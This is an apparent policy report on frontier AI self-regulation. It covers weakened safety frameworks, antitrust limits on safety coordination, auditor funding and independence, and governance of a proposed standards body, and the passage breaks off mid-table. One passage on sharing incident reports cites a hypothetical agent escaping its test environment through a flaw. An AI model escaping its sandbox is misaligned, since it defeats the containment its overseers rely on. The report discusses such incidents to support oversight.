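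A company can also avoid breaking its commitments by revising them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that could be found and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Of the changes to these commitments, 75 percent weakened or removed one. For 64 percent of the significant changes, the company's own account of the revision would not have told a reader what had changed and in which direction. Even when a mention of the general subject counted as announcing a change, 30 percent were unannounced. Companies failed to identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

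Zhu counted a commitment as weaker if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, which makes the overall picture look worse. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed about a third of the entries individually, but no second person coded them independently. Some of the weakened promises may also have been unwise in the first place. The companies differ greatly in how they disclose changes. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every change in recent versions of its main policy, while xAI published no account of its revisions.

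The laws that now refer to these frameworks may not stop companies from loosening them. California requires large developers that change their framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but they don't have to list each change. The state can also fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to keep its promises but also to make fewer of them. A shared standard would help because no company could loosen it alone, though the members together still could, as the history of PG-13 suggests.

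*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compared several systems of AI governance and rated the voluntary commitments as failing on four of six measures and strained on the other two. It criticised the companies for defining what safety means, testing themselves against that definition and interpreting the results. The paper assessed how the commitments are designed. The evidence on how companies behave is more mixed, since the leading ones did much of what they had promised the White House.

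### What the better cases have in common

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who had earlier studied Responsible Care with Lenox, says that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. These programmes also judge compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members a forum for negotiating new rules.

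The evidence for outside pressure is the most consistent. INPO had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, chemical distributors feared losing their suppliers, and cinemas and game shops faced pressure from Congress and undercover checks by teenagers. Members of Responsible Care had only a general fear of new laws, and no single member could do much to prevent them by cutting its own pollution. Pressure seems to work better when it falls on the company that misbehaves.

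The cases are less clear about whether checks need to be impartial. INPO's inspectors came from the industry, yet they appear to have changed how plants were run. Independent certifiers had no measurable effect on accidents in the chemical industry. What inspectors look at may matter as much as who employs them. INPO's teams watched operators at work, and the Federal Trade Commission sent teenagers to try to buy tickets to R-rated films. A check on whether a company has a written procedure is easier to pass and reveals less. For AI, that favours testing the model and the company's actual security over reviewing its safety framework.

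A forum for changing the rules is useful when technology moves quickly, but members can use it to loosen the rules as well as improve them. Outsiders can tell which is happening if they have a fixed measure that members don't control. Researchers could tell that Responsible Care was not reducing pollution because chemical companies could not redefine a pound of toxic emissions. AI has no measure as settled as that, and if a standards body rewrote its tests every quarter, progress would be hard to follow unless it also kept using some of the old ones.

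SAFA could also make its own effect easier to measure than INPO's. If it recorded how each company performed before joining, and continued to test the models of companies that stayed outside, researchers would have the comparison that the nuclear industry never provided. The founders' performance would have to be recorded before their own membership begins.

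## When common safety rules break competition law

A standards body can change what companies do only if they follow the same rules, but US competition law (also called antitrust law) limits what rivals can agree to do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A few kinds of agreement, such as those that fix prices or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them.

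A customer or rival that wins such a case can collect three times its losses. Lawyers at AI companies therefore have reason to be cautious even about agreements that would probably survive in court.

### Standards and slowdowns

The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp applied these rules to AI in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), three days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. He doubted that a "naked" agreement to restrain innovation, one that is not part of a wider joint project, would work. He argued that competing companies will choose the amount of innovation that earns them the most, which will almost certainly be much less than the best amount for the public.

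Suppose three developers each release a new model every four months, mainly because they fear losing customers to one another. If they agree to release one a year, each saves the cost of two models a year, whether or not it spends the extra time on safety. A court can't easily tell a slowdown for safety from a slowdown for profit, because the companies do the same thing in both cases.

As an example of how courts have treated such agreements, Hovenkamp linked to a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused American car makers of agreeing to hold back anti-pollution equipment. The companies settled without admitting it. Cooperation between rivals can delay safety improvements as well as dangerous products. Hovenkamp conceded that courts might accept an agreement they would normally reject if the threat were powerful enough.

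He was much more optimistic about standards. About 600 private organisations write them in the United States, for products from building materials to medical devices. The Supreme Court first approved standard setting by competitors in 1925, became very suspicious of private safety standards in the 1960s, and now applies the rule of reason to any that are not a cover for a cartel. Under that rule, a challenger must show that the body has the power to restrict output or set monopoly prices, and that its standard actually limits competition on price or quality. A body that covers a whole industry usually has that power, so most disputes are about the standard.

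In *Eliason*, the leading decision on that point, a manufacturer of commercial refrigerators sued after the National Sanitation Foundation rejected its design, and lost. The court said that a challenger must prove either that the body discriminated against it relative to its competitors, or that the body's conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". It noted that the foundation's requirements were objectively reasonable and that manufacturers could follow them before selling a product. Under this test, Cohere, whose chief executive has called the AI companies' plans a cartel, could not win merely by showing that its rivals wrote a standard or that meeting it was expensive.

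### Four Supreme Court cases

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, writes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 it was close to approving plastic conduit, piping that protects a building's electrical wires and competes with steel conduit. Steel makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and the proposal failed by four votes. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court let an antitrust verdict against the largest steel conduit maker stand, even though the company had not broken the association's rules. The association later reversed its position, and plastic conduit is now widely used, according to Hovenkamp.

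*Hydrolevel* (1982) shows that the body itself can be liable. Hydrolevel made a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the market leader sat on the relevant committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the committee chairman's reply implied that they were unsafe. The market leader's salesmen used the reply against Hydrolevel. The Supreme Court held the society responsible for what its volunteers had done in its name, although it had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. An AI body that relied on its members' engineers would run the same risk.

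In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association of engineers forbade its members to compete on price for contracts. It argued that engineers who bid low would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition among engineers was too dangerous.

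This ruling is a serious problem for AI companies, because their best argument for common rules is that competition makes each of them rush. The lawyer Nicholas Felstead, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), suggests that courts might treat AI more leniently because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the companies would have to base their argument mainly on the size of the danger.

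The fourth case, *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), concerned a body with government power. State law gave practising dentists six of the board's eight seats. After dentists complained about cheap teeth-whitening services, the board sent letters ordering non-dentists to stop offering them. State agencies are normally immune from federal antitrust law, but the Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people active in the market is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision and be able to veto it.

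A state therefore could not make SAFA immune just by adopting it as an official regulator. But Congress can exempt a federal body outright. A supervisor who can overrule the private body would also help with the constitutional objection to giving such a body public power.

### Four things an AI body might do

Publishing a test method is the safest of four acts that SAFA might take, because any developer can use the method, criticise it or ignore it, and nobody has agreed to sell less. The main legal difficulty is that Hassabis wanted the tests to stay secret, whereas the court in *Eliason* gave weight to requirements that manufacturers could follow in advance. SAFA could publish what the tests cover and the score needed to pass but keep the questions secret, as school examiners do.

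Sharing incident reports is also fairly safe if the reports contain only technical facts. A report that an agent escaped its test environment through a particular flaw helps other developers fix that flaw. If the report adds that the developer has moved its launch from March to June, other developers could use that commercial information to delay their own launches. The body's staff could remove such details before passing a report on. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) encouraged similar sharing by stating that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

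Refusing to approve a non-member's model is riskier, and the risk depends on who decides and how the company can respond. If independent examiners apply published criteria equally to everyone, the rejected company would probably lose an antitrust suit under *Eliason*. It would have a stronger case under *Allied Tube* and *Hydrolevel* if the founders' employees voted on a rival's model. Allowing an appeal to people with no stake in the market would reduce the risk, as would giving the company a written explanation it could use to fix the model.

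The consequences of refusing a certificate matter because a certificate that customers can ignore excludes nobody. In a 1960s case, a gas industry association refused its seal of approval to a maker of burners, and gas companies then refused to supply gas for them. The Supreme Court allowed the maker to sue. Google runs both a cloud service and an app store. If it agreed with SAFA's other founders to keep unapproved models off both, a rejected developer could call the agreement a boycott. But without some refusal of this kind, SAFA would have few ways to enforce its standards.

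Agreeing to delay training or release is the riskiest of the four. Felstead (2025) showed in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the details matter here too, by examining four versions of a pause proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In each version, developers stop work on a type of model after a test finds a dangerous ability, and resume once they have made the model safe.

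| Version | What the developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides for itself to stop, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because they have made no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to stop when a member's model fails | High, because a court could treat it as an automatically illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with one auditor, who tells them all to stop when any model fails | Still substantial, because one company's failure halts its rivals, but easier to defend |
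| Legal requirement | They stop because a law tells them to | None |

A voluntary pause by one developer is legally safe but does little if the others carry on. In his 2026 article, Felstead observed that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists. A company that relied on them to make sure its rivals had stopped would therefore be creating evidence against itself.

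Requiring models to pass a safety test before release also delays launches, but a developer that passes early can launch early, so it gains from being good at safety. If developers agree that nobody will launch before June, even one with a safe model has to wait. A required test looks more like a standard than such an agreement does, and SAFA would face less risk under competition law if it set conditions for release and let each company decide its own timetable.

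### The first lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). It alleges that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public.

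Amodei wrote that certain conversations about safety would require a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a law, and the next day the company confirmed that its work with Anthropic and Google had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to, because *Professional Engineers* rejected public safety as a justification for restraining competition.

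The alleged agreement is the weak point of the case. Executives can all favour a slowdown without promising one another anything, and talks about a standards body are not a promise to release fewer models. A request for legal permission is also odd evidence against the company that made it. Still, the case shows how quickly a public call for coordination can become evidence, and the companies have to pay lawyers even if they win.

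### The Banks and Schiff bill

Two months earlier, on 23 July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to remove some of this risk. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information and help each other deal with certain AI security risks, and they could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce those risks. These risks include theft by a hostile country, assistance with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that make the other dangers likely.

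Companies that wanted to coordinate a delay would first have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, explaining the risk and the restriction's scope. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did had another purpose. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a plan that was likely to make AI more dangerous overall.

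These are real safeguards, but the bill has gaps. Companies would have to notify the government of a delay but would not have to wait for its approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last. The notices would be exempt from public records requests, so customers and competitors might never learn of an agreement they had grounds to challenge.

Banks's office said in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, boycotts and other anticompetitive conduct. In the bill's text, however, those limits apply only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreements to delay or limit AI. The text also doesn't require the AI to belong to the companies making the agreement, so three developers might claim protection for jointly keeping a fourth company's model off their cloud services. They would still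 have to prove that their purpose was safety, but they could be sincere about safety and also gain from the fourth company's absence.

The bill is before the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the tracker PolicySoup (2026). A matching House bill has sponsors from both parties. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had also tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into this year's defence bill.

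### Whether the companies need an exemption

Supporters of the bill say that fear of lawsuits already prevents useful safety work. The fullest version of this argument is Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by people who advised the bill's sponsors through the Law Reform Institute. Its main example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. Chinese companies have done this to American models on a large scale, and each American company sees only some of the suspicious accounts. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

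The article also describes a case where delay might benefit the public. The government asks developers for up to 30 days to examine a new model. If several companies were willing to allow more time, but none wanted to launch later than the others, they would have to coordinate, and their lawyers would probably forbid it. The Justice Department and the FTC often take months to give guidance on a specific plan, which is too slow when researchers discover a dangerous flaw.

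Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption, but he was describing conversations his members had not had, which is better evidence than a general complaint about uncertainty. Other evidence suggests the law blocks less cooperation than the companies imply. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, the Forum already runs an information-sharing scheme, and the talks about SAFA went ahead without an exemption. Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

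Critics doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety, and they doubt the motive for requesting one. In a Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" and offered a way to structure safety talks until Washington shows real leadership. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests, because several existing legal routes offer some protection.

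Like the critics, most of the antitrust specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce questioned in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they did not necessarily share the critics' view of the motive. They wanted guidance from the government instead. One pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the major developers had already shown that safety did not drive them, and preferred regulation. The Chamber published the answers without names or a count, so they are more a sample of expert arguments than a survey.

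Officials have also been hostile. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He thought such companies were asking for barriers to protect them from new competitors. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported the same complaint from the administration.

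Ferguson may be more open to guidance. When the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, he voted against the withdrawal, as Felstead (2026) noted in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. The two agencies have since asked for public comments on new guidelines, and several groups urged them to cover AI safety. Companies would learn from guidance what the federal government intends to prosecute, but neither guidance nor encouragement from the White House would stop customers or state governments from suing.

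An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, also offers protection against private lawsuits. Courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that lose pay only the actual damages instead of three times that amount. The Act also guarantees the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. It could therefore help SAFA write tests and run joint research, but not coordinate a pause.

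The case for an antitrust exemption is much stronger for some of SAFA's possible work than for the rest. Writing tests needs no exemption, and guidance or a law limited to information sharing could address most concerns about incident reports and distillation. Only a coordinated delay clearly needs new legislation, but companies would also gain the most from abusing an exemption for it. If Congress thinks such a delay is sometimes necessary, it could decide when one is required and make every developer comply.

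The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report on them, so companies do not have to agree among themselves to do so. But European law does not require pauses in the same way. European competition rules are favourable to joint research. Felstead quotes a 2023 regulation stating that such cooperation is most likely to promote progress when the partners bring complementary skills. That reasoning would support developers who pool their knowledge to build better safety tests, but it offers little support for agreements to do less research.

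## Who pays, and who chooses the examiner

Companies that agree on common safety standards still have to decide who pays for the tests and who picks the people who run them. Because frontier testing is so expensive, most of the money will probably come from the AI industry. Its funding could still be "independent" in any of three senses:

- The money comes from outside the industry, for instance from taxpayers or a charity.
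- The industry pays, but no firm can withhold its money when it dislikes a decision.
- The firm under examination neither picks its examiner nor pays it directly.

A body can have one kind of independence without the others. Film-makers pay CARA a fee for each film, but CARA picks the raters. Conversely, a government could fund an AI standards body entirely from taxes and still let each developer hire its own auditor, who would have a reason to please the developer.

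### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on choosing and paying examiners comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), and plants reported paying only 24,000 on average. At that price, many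 auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
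3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges checked a sample of these plants too. For airborne particles from boiler chimneys, the plants' auditors had reported 7 percent of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. The auditors put 73 percent of readings just under the limit, where the colleges found only 19 percent. They rarely invented very clean results, which might have looked suspicious.

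Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 80 percent, to about 5 percent of readings. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants with the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

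The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, a modest drop relative to how much readings vary. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attributed this to how the regulator penalized plants. It usually threatened them with closure or ordered their power cut off when they exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but seldom when they were only slightly over, so slightly dirty plants had little to fear from an honest report. Capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves the average drop, although the plants concerned had bad records and those readings were probably real.

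Honest reports changed behaviour because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. An honest report on an AI model would do much less if nobody had the power to act on it.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one alone. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped when pay for accuracy began, which hints that the pay mattered, although this comparison was not part of the random design. The changes also support one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a central pool would not stop them from looking for a lenient one. Without repeat checks, auditors could take the higher pay and keep inventing numbers.

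The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they checked. Still, the result helps to explain why outside certifiers made no measurable difference to accidents in the American chemical industry. Gujarat's auditors were already outsiders before the experiment, and that was not enough to make them honest.

### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

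Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap to study whether ratings depend on who pays for them.

A study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy or safer bonds would not explain the rise, since either should have raised Moody's ratings too.

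S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that this saved an issuer about 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. The ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a different explanation for the same rise. It found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers, which suggests that their ratings contained more information. A company may tell an agency more when it is a paying client, and some of what the agency learns may be good news. This could also explain why weaker bonds gained most, since private information matters more when a company's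 finances are in doubt. Conflicts of interest and better information could both have raised ratings, so the study by Jiang and colleagues is good evidence that charging issuers changes ratings but weaker evidence that it makes them worse.

If an AI developer pays its auditor, the possible benefit is that it might show the auditor more of its model. A standards body could get much of that benefit without letting the developer hire the auditor, by making access a condition of certification.

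Money from outside the industry can bring its own bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes experimental research in which investor-paid ratings were biased by the client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors who could spot a poor rating. A taxpayer-funded AI testing body would depend on a government that may want its country's developers to move faster, and a charity that funded one might have firm views of its own about AI.

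### The auditors' watchdog

In 1977, after a large bankruptcy and a series of bribery scandals, the US Congress considered regulating the firms that audit companies' accounts. The profession's trade association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, offered self-regulation instead and created a Public Oversight Board to supervise it. Its members represented the public, but accounting firms paid for the board through their dues.

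The main part of the system was peer review, in which an accounting firm chose and paid another firm to check its quality controls. Charles Bowsher, the board's last chairman, told the Senate in 2002 that the early reviews had brought real improvements but people had come to see the process as "clubby".

The firms' control of the money mattered in 2000. A consultant had found 8,064 violations of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers over two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Will Consider Rules to Curb Conflicts of Interest by Auditors*. In many cases, auditors or their relatives had invested in companies the firm audited. The SEC asked the board to review whether the largest firms were following the rules. In early May, the institute's section for firms that audit public companies told the board that it would stop paying for the review.

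In *Renewing the Covenant With Investors*, SEC chairman Levitt (2000) called this "a significant setback to self-regulation". He asked the other large firms to reject the cut-off, as Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers had done. Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Renews Push for More Oversight of Auditors* (2000) reports that the institute said it had only suspended the money until everyone agreed on the scope of the review, and that it soon restored the funding. Lynn Turner, the SEC's chief accountant in 2000, later recalled the firms "withholding all your funding" in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Lynn Turner on Legislation That Would Eliminate the PCAOB*. The records from 2000 support a narrower account, in which the firms cut off money for one project.

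The SEC (2000) explained in a letter that the funding cut-off led its staff to negotiate a substitute for the review it had first requested. Under the new terms, the board would oversee tests of the firms' systems and controls, and its public reports would not disclose violations. The firms obtained these terms through a short suspension of funding, without having to close the board.

An expert panel then recommended that the board control its own budget. Instead, the board's new charter capped the budget at $5.2 million, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The panel also proposed making the board the client for peer reviews, which would have weakened the tie between reviewers and the firms they reviewed, but the institute rejected the proposal.

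The board closed in May 2002, a few months after the energy company Enron collapsed and discredited its auditors. Money was part of the reason, but Bowsher said the immediate cause was an SEC plan for a new regulator. The SEC had worked out the plan privately with the institute and the five largest firms, without consulting the board.

### A levy set in law

Later in 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit supervised by the SEC. It employs its own inspectors, so audit firms no longer choose who inspects them. It also collects a levy required by law. PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* explains that most of the money comes from the companies whose accounts need auditing, with a share from brokers. The audit firms pay only registration and annual fees. An audit firm that dislikes an inspection therefore cannot cut the inspectors' budget.

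The PCAOB cannot raise its own income by fining more firms, because the statute (reproduced on GovInfo) requires its fines to fund scholarships for accounting students.

The levy has supported a much larger organisation than the old dues did. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, of which the levy is to supply $306.0 million (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The total is about 70 times the cap on the old board's budget, though prices have risen since and the PCAOB does inspections that firms used to do for one another.

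Although a levy funds the PCAOB, its supervisor, the SEC, still controls its budget and appoints its board. Under the process described in the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the SEC reviews a draft budget, sends back comments and must approve both the final budget and the levy. The PCAOB's chair resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and the SEC has since replaced the board members, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. In January 2026, the SEC cut the budget by 9.4 percent, the chair's pay by 52 percent and the other members' pay by 42 percent, CFO Dive reported.

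The PCAOB's policies have changed as well. In August it planned to close the office that represents investors, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). It has also proposed to stop requiring the largest audit firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Law360). In November the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

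Atkins has defended the SEC's close control of the budget by saying that the levy "functions as a tax" (King & Spalding, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026). That is a fair argument for checking the spending of a private body that companies must fund. Lower pay and a smaller budget do not prove that inspections have weakened, and people had complained about the PCAOB's salaries for years. But officials who wanted weaker inspections would have the same powers over pay and the budget.

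The reform also left one conflict of interest in place. Companies still hire and pay the auditors who check their accounts, as plants in Gujarat hired and paid theirs. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen had urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not.

FINRA's income comes more directly from the firms it regulates. It charges members mainly according to their revenue, number of brokers and trading. A firm cannot stop paying in protest without giving up its business with the public, so this income is fairly secure. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects. According to its financial principles, it accounts for fines separately, ignores them when setting staff pay and uses them for purposes such as new technology and investor education. These rules reduce the temptation to fine firms for the money, but less than sending the fines to scholarships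 does.

### Paying for AI tests

SAFA could adopt some of these arrangements by itself, while others would need a law. Each would prevent a different kind of pressure.

| Arrangement | What it would prevent | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy | A developer cutting the budget after a bad result, or letting rivals pay its share | Pressure from officials who control the levy |
| Multi-year commitment | A developer withdrawing its money before the term ends | Pressure as renewal approaches, and developers that never sign |
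| Random assignment of accredited auditors, with pay from a central pool | A developer shopping for a lenient auditor or dropping a strict one | Auditors who hope to work for the developer, and weak accreditation |

Only Congress could impose a levy on developers that refuse to join. Without Congress, the closest SAFA's founders could come is a multi-year funding commitment. Suppose the body needs $300 million a year and each of the three founders promises $100 million a year for five years. A founder that gets a bad result in the first year has to keep paying for four more. If the bad result comes in the fifth year, the founder can hint that it may not renew, and the staff will know that a third of their budget is at risk.

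The founders could avoid this by paying five years ahead. They would put $1.5 billion into a trust at the start and add $300 million each year to keep it five years ahead. If a founder left, the body would then have several years to replace that founder's share. The cost is high but small compared with what these companies spend on computing, and money held in a trust is safer than a promise to pay.

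The body should also receive its funding in cash rather than borrowed computing power, because a developer could take the computers back during a dispute. With cash, the body can buy computing elsewhere. AI companies, especially Google with its large cloud business, might prefer to lend computing power. Neither cash nor computing power gives examiners access to an unreleased model, so the founders would have to promise that separately.

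Even if SAFA had secure funding, a strict auditor could lose clients if developers hired their own auditors from its approved list. SAFA could instead choose the auditors at random and pay them from its own budget, without waiting for Congress. Research on FINRA's arbitrators, whom the firms help to choose, supports the same conclusion as the Gujarat experiment.

### If few auditors can do the work

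Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they all measured the same pollutants with standard equipment. Far fewer organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone build a biological weapon. If four can do it, but one has advised the developer and another is busy, only two are left to choose from. Random assignment is impossible if only one has the necessary laboratory or security clearance.

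Auditors may also need months to learn how a developer's systems work, and randomly assigning auditors again for every model would waste that effort. Duflo and colleagues expected this problem in complex fields such as financial auditing and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year. A longer assignment gives an auditor more time to become friendly with the developer's staff, so repeat checks by a second team would matter more.

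The shortage weakens the case for a lottery more than the case for a central pool. An auditor with five clients of equal size loses a fifth of its income if one leaves. Scarcity is not a reliable safeguard against this pressure. A developer with few alternatives may hesitate to dismiss its auditor, and auditors in a small market have a reputation to protect, but five firms dominated American auditing when Enron failed. If a standards body pays a fixed fee and decides when the assignment ends, the auditor does not have to worry about losing the developer's business, even if everyone knows in advance which auditor will get the job.

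Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where engineering colleges could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. Two competent teams can disagree about how dangerous a model is. If their pay depended on agreeing, an auditor who noticed an unusual danger would have a reason to keep quiet. A better check would be for the body to plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors find and report it.

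A central pool could also ease the shortage of auditors over time. When the Gujarat researchers offered a fee that covered the work, more auditors volunteered than they could use. Steady fees might likewise persuade universities and security firms to train AI auditors. But if SAFA set qualifications that only two or three organisations met, its founders would largely have chosen their own examiners before any draw.

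## Who controls the board, and what the public can see

A standards body with secure funding and randomly chosen examiners can still be weak, because its board decides what the examiners look for and what happens after a bad result. The balance of power on a board can also change long after the founders set it. At FINRA, public governors currently outnumber industry governors, under an arrangement that dates from a 1996 SEC order. On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC for permission to give the industry a majority.

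### How the public got its majority

FINRA's predecessor, NASD, regulated stockbrokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where many of them traded. In September 1995 an NASD committee recommended separating the regulator from the market. Each would have its own board, with public members in half the seats, under a parent board with a public majority. According to FINRA's *Notice To Members 95-84*, the committee also wanted public members who knew enough about the markets to "play a meaningful role in governance". NASD moved its regulatory work into a subsidiary, NASD Regulation, in 1996.

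On 8 August 1996 the SEC made reform compulsory by ordering NASD, which had failed to police the dealers who avoided odd-eighth quotes, to comply with 14 undertakings. One required substantial public and non-industry representation in NASD's governance, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). Another protected an internal audit department that reported to a body with a public and non-industry majority. When NASD reorganised in 1997 to make decisions faster, it aimed to preserve the committee's principles and the undertakings, according to FINRA's *Notice to Members 97-75*.

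NASD gave up Nasdaq altogether in 2006. The next year it combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, under by-laws that the SEC (2007) approved. The new board had eleven public governors, ten industry governors and two chief executives. Seven of the industry seats belonged to member firms of different sizes. The SEC (2008) described this arrangement as balancing public and industry representation.

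### What FINRA has asked for

| | Current rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Size of board | 16 to 25 | 13 to 20 |
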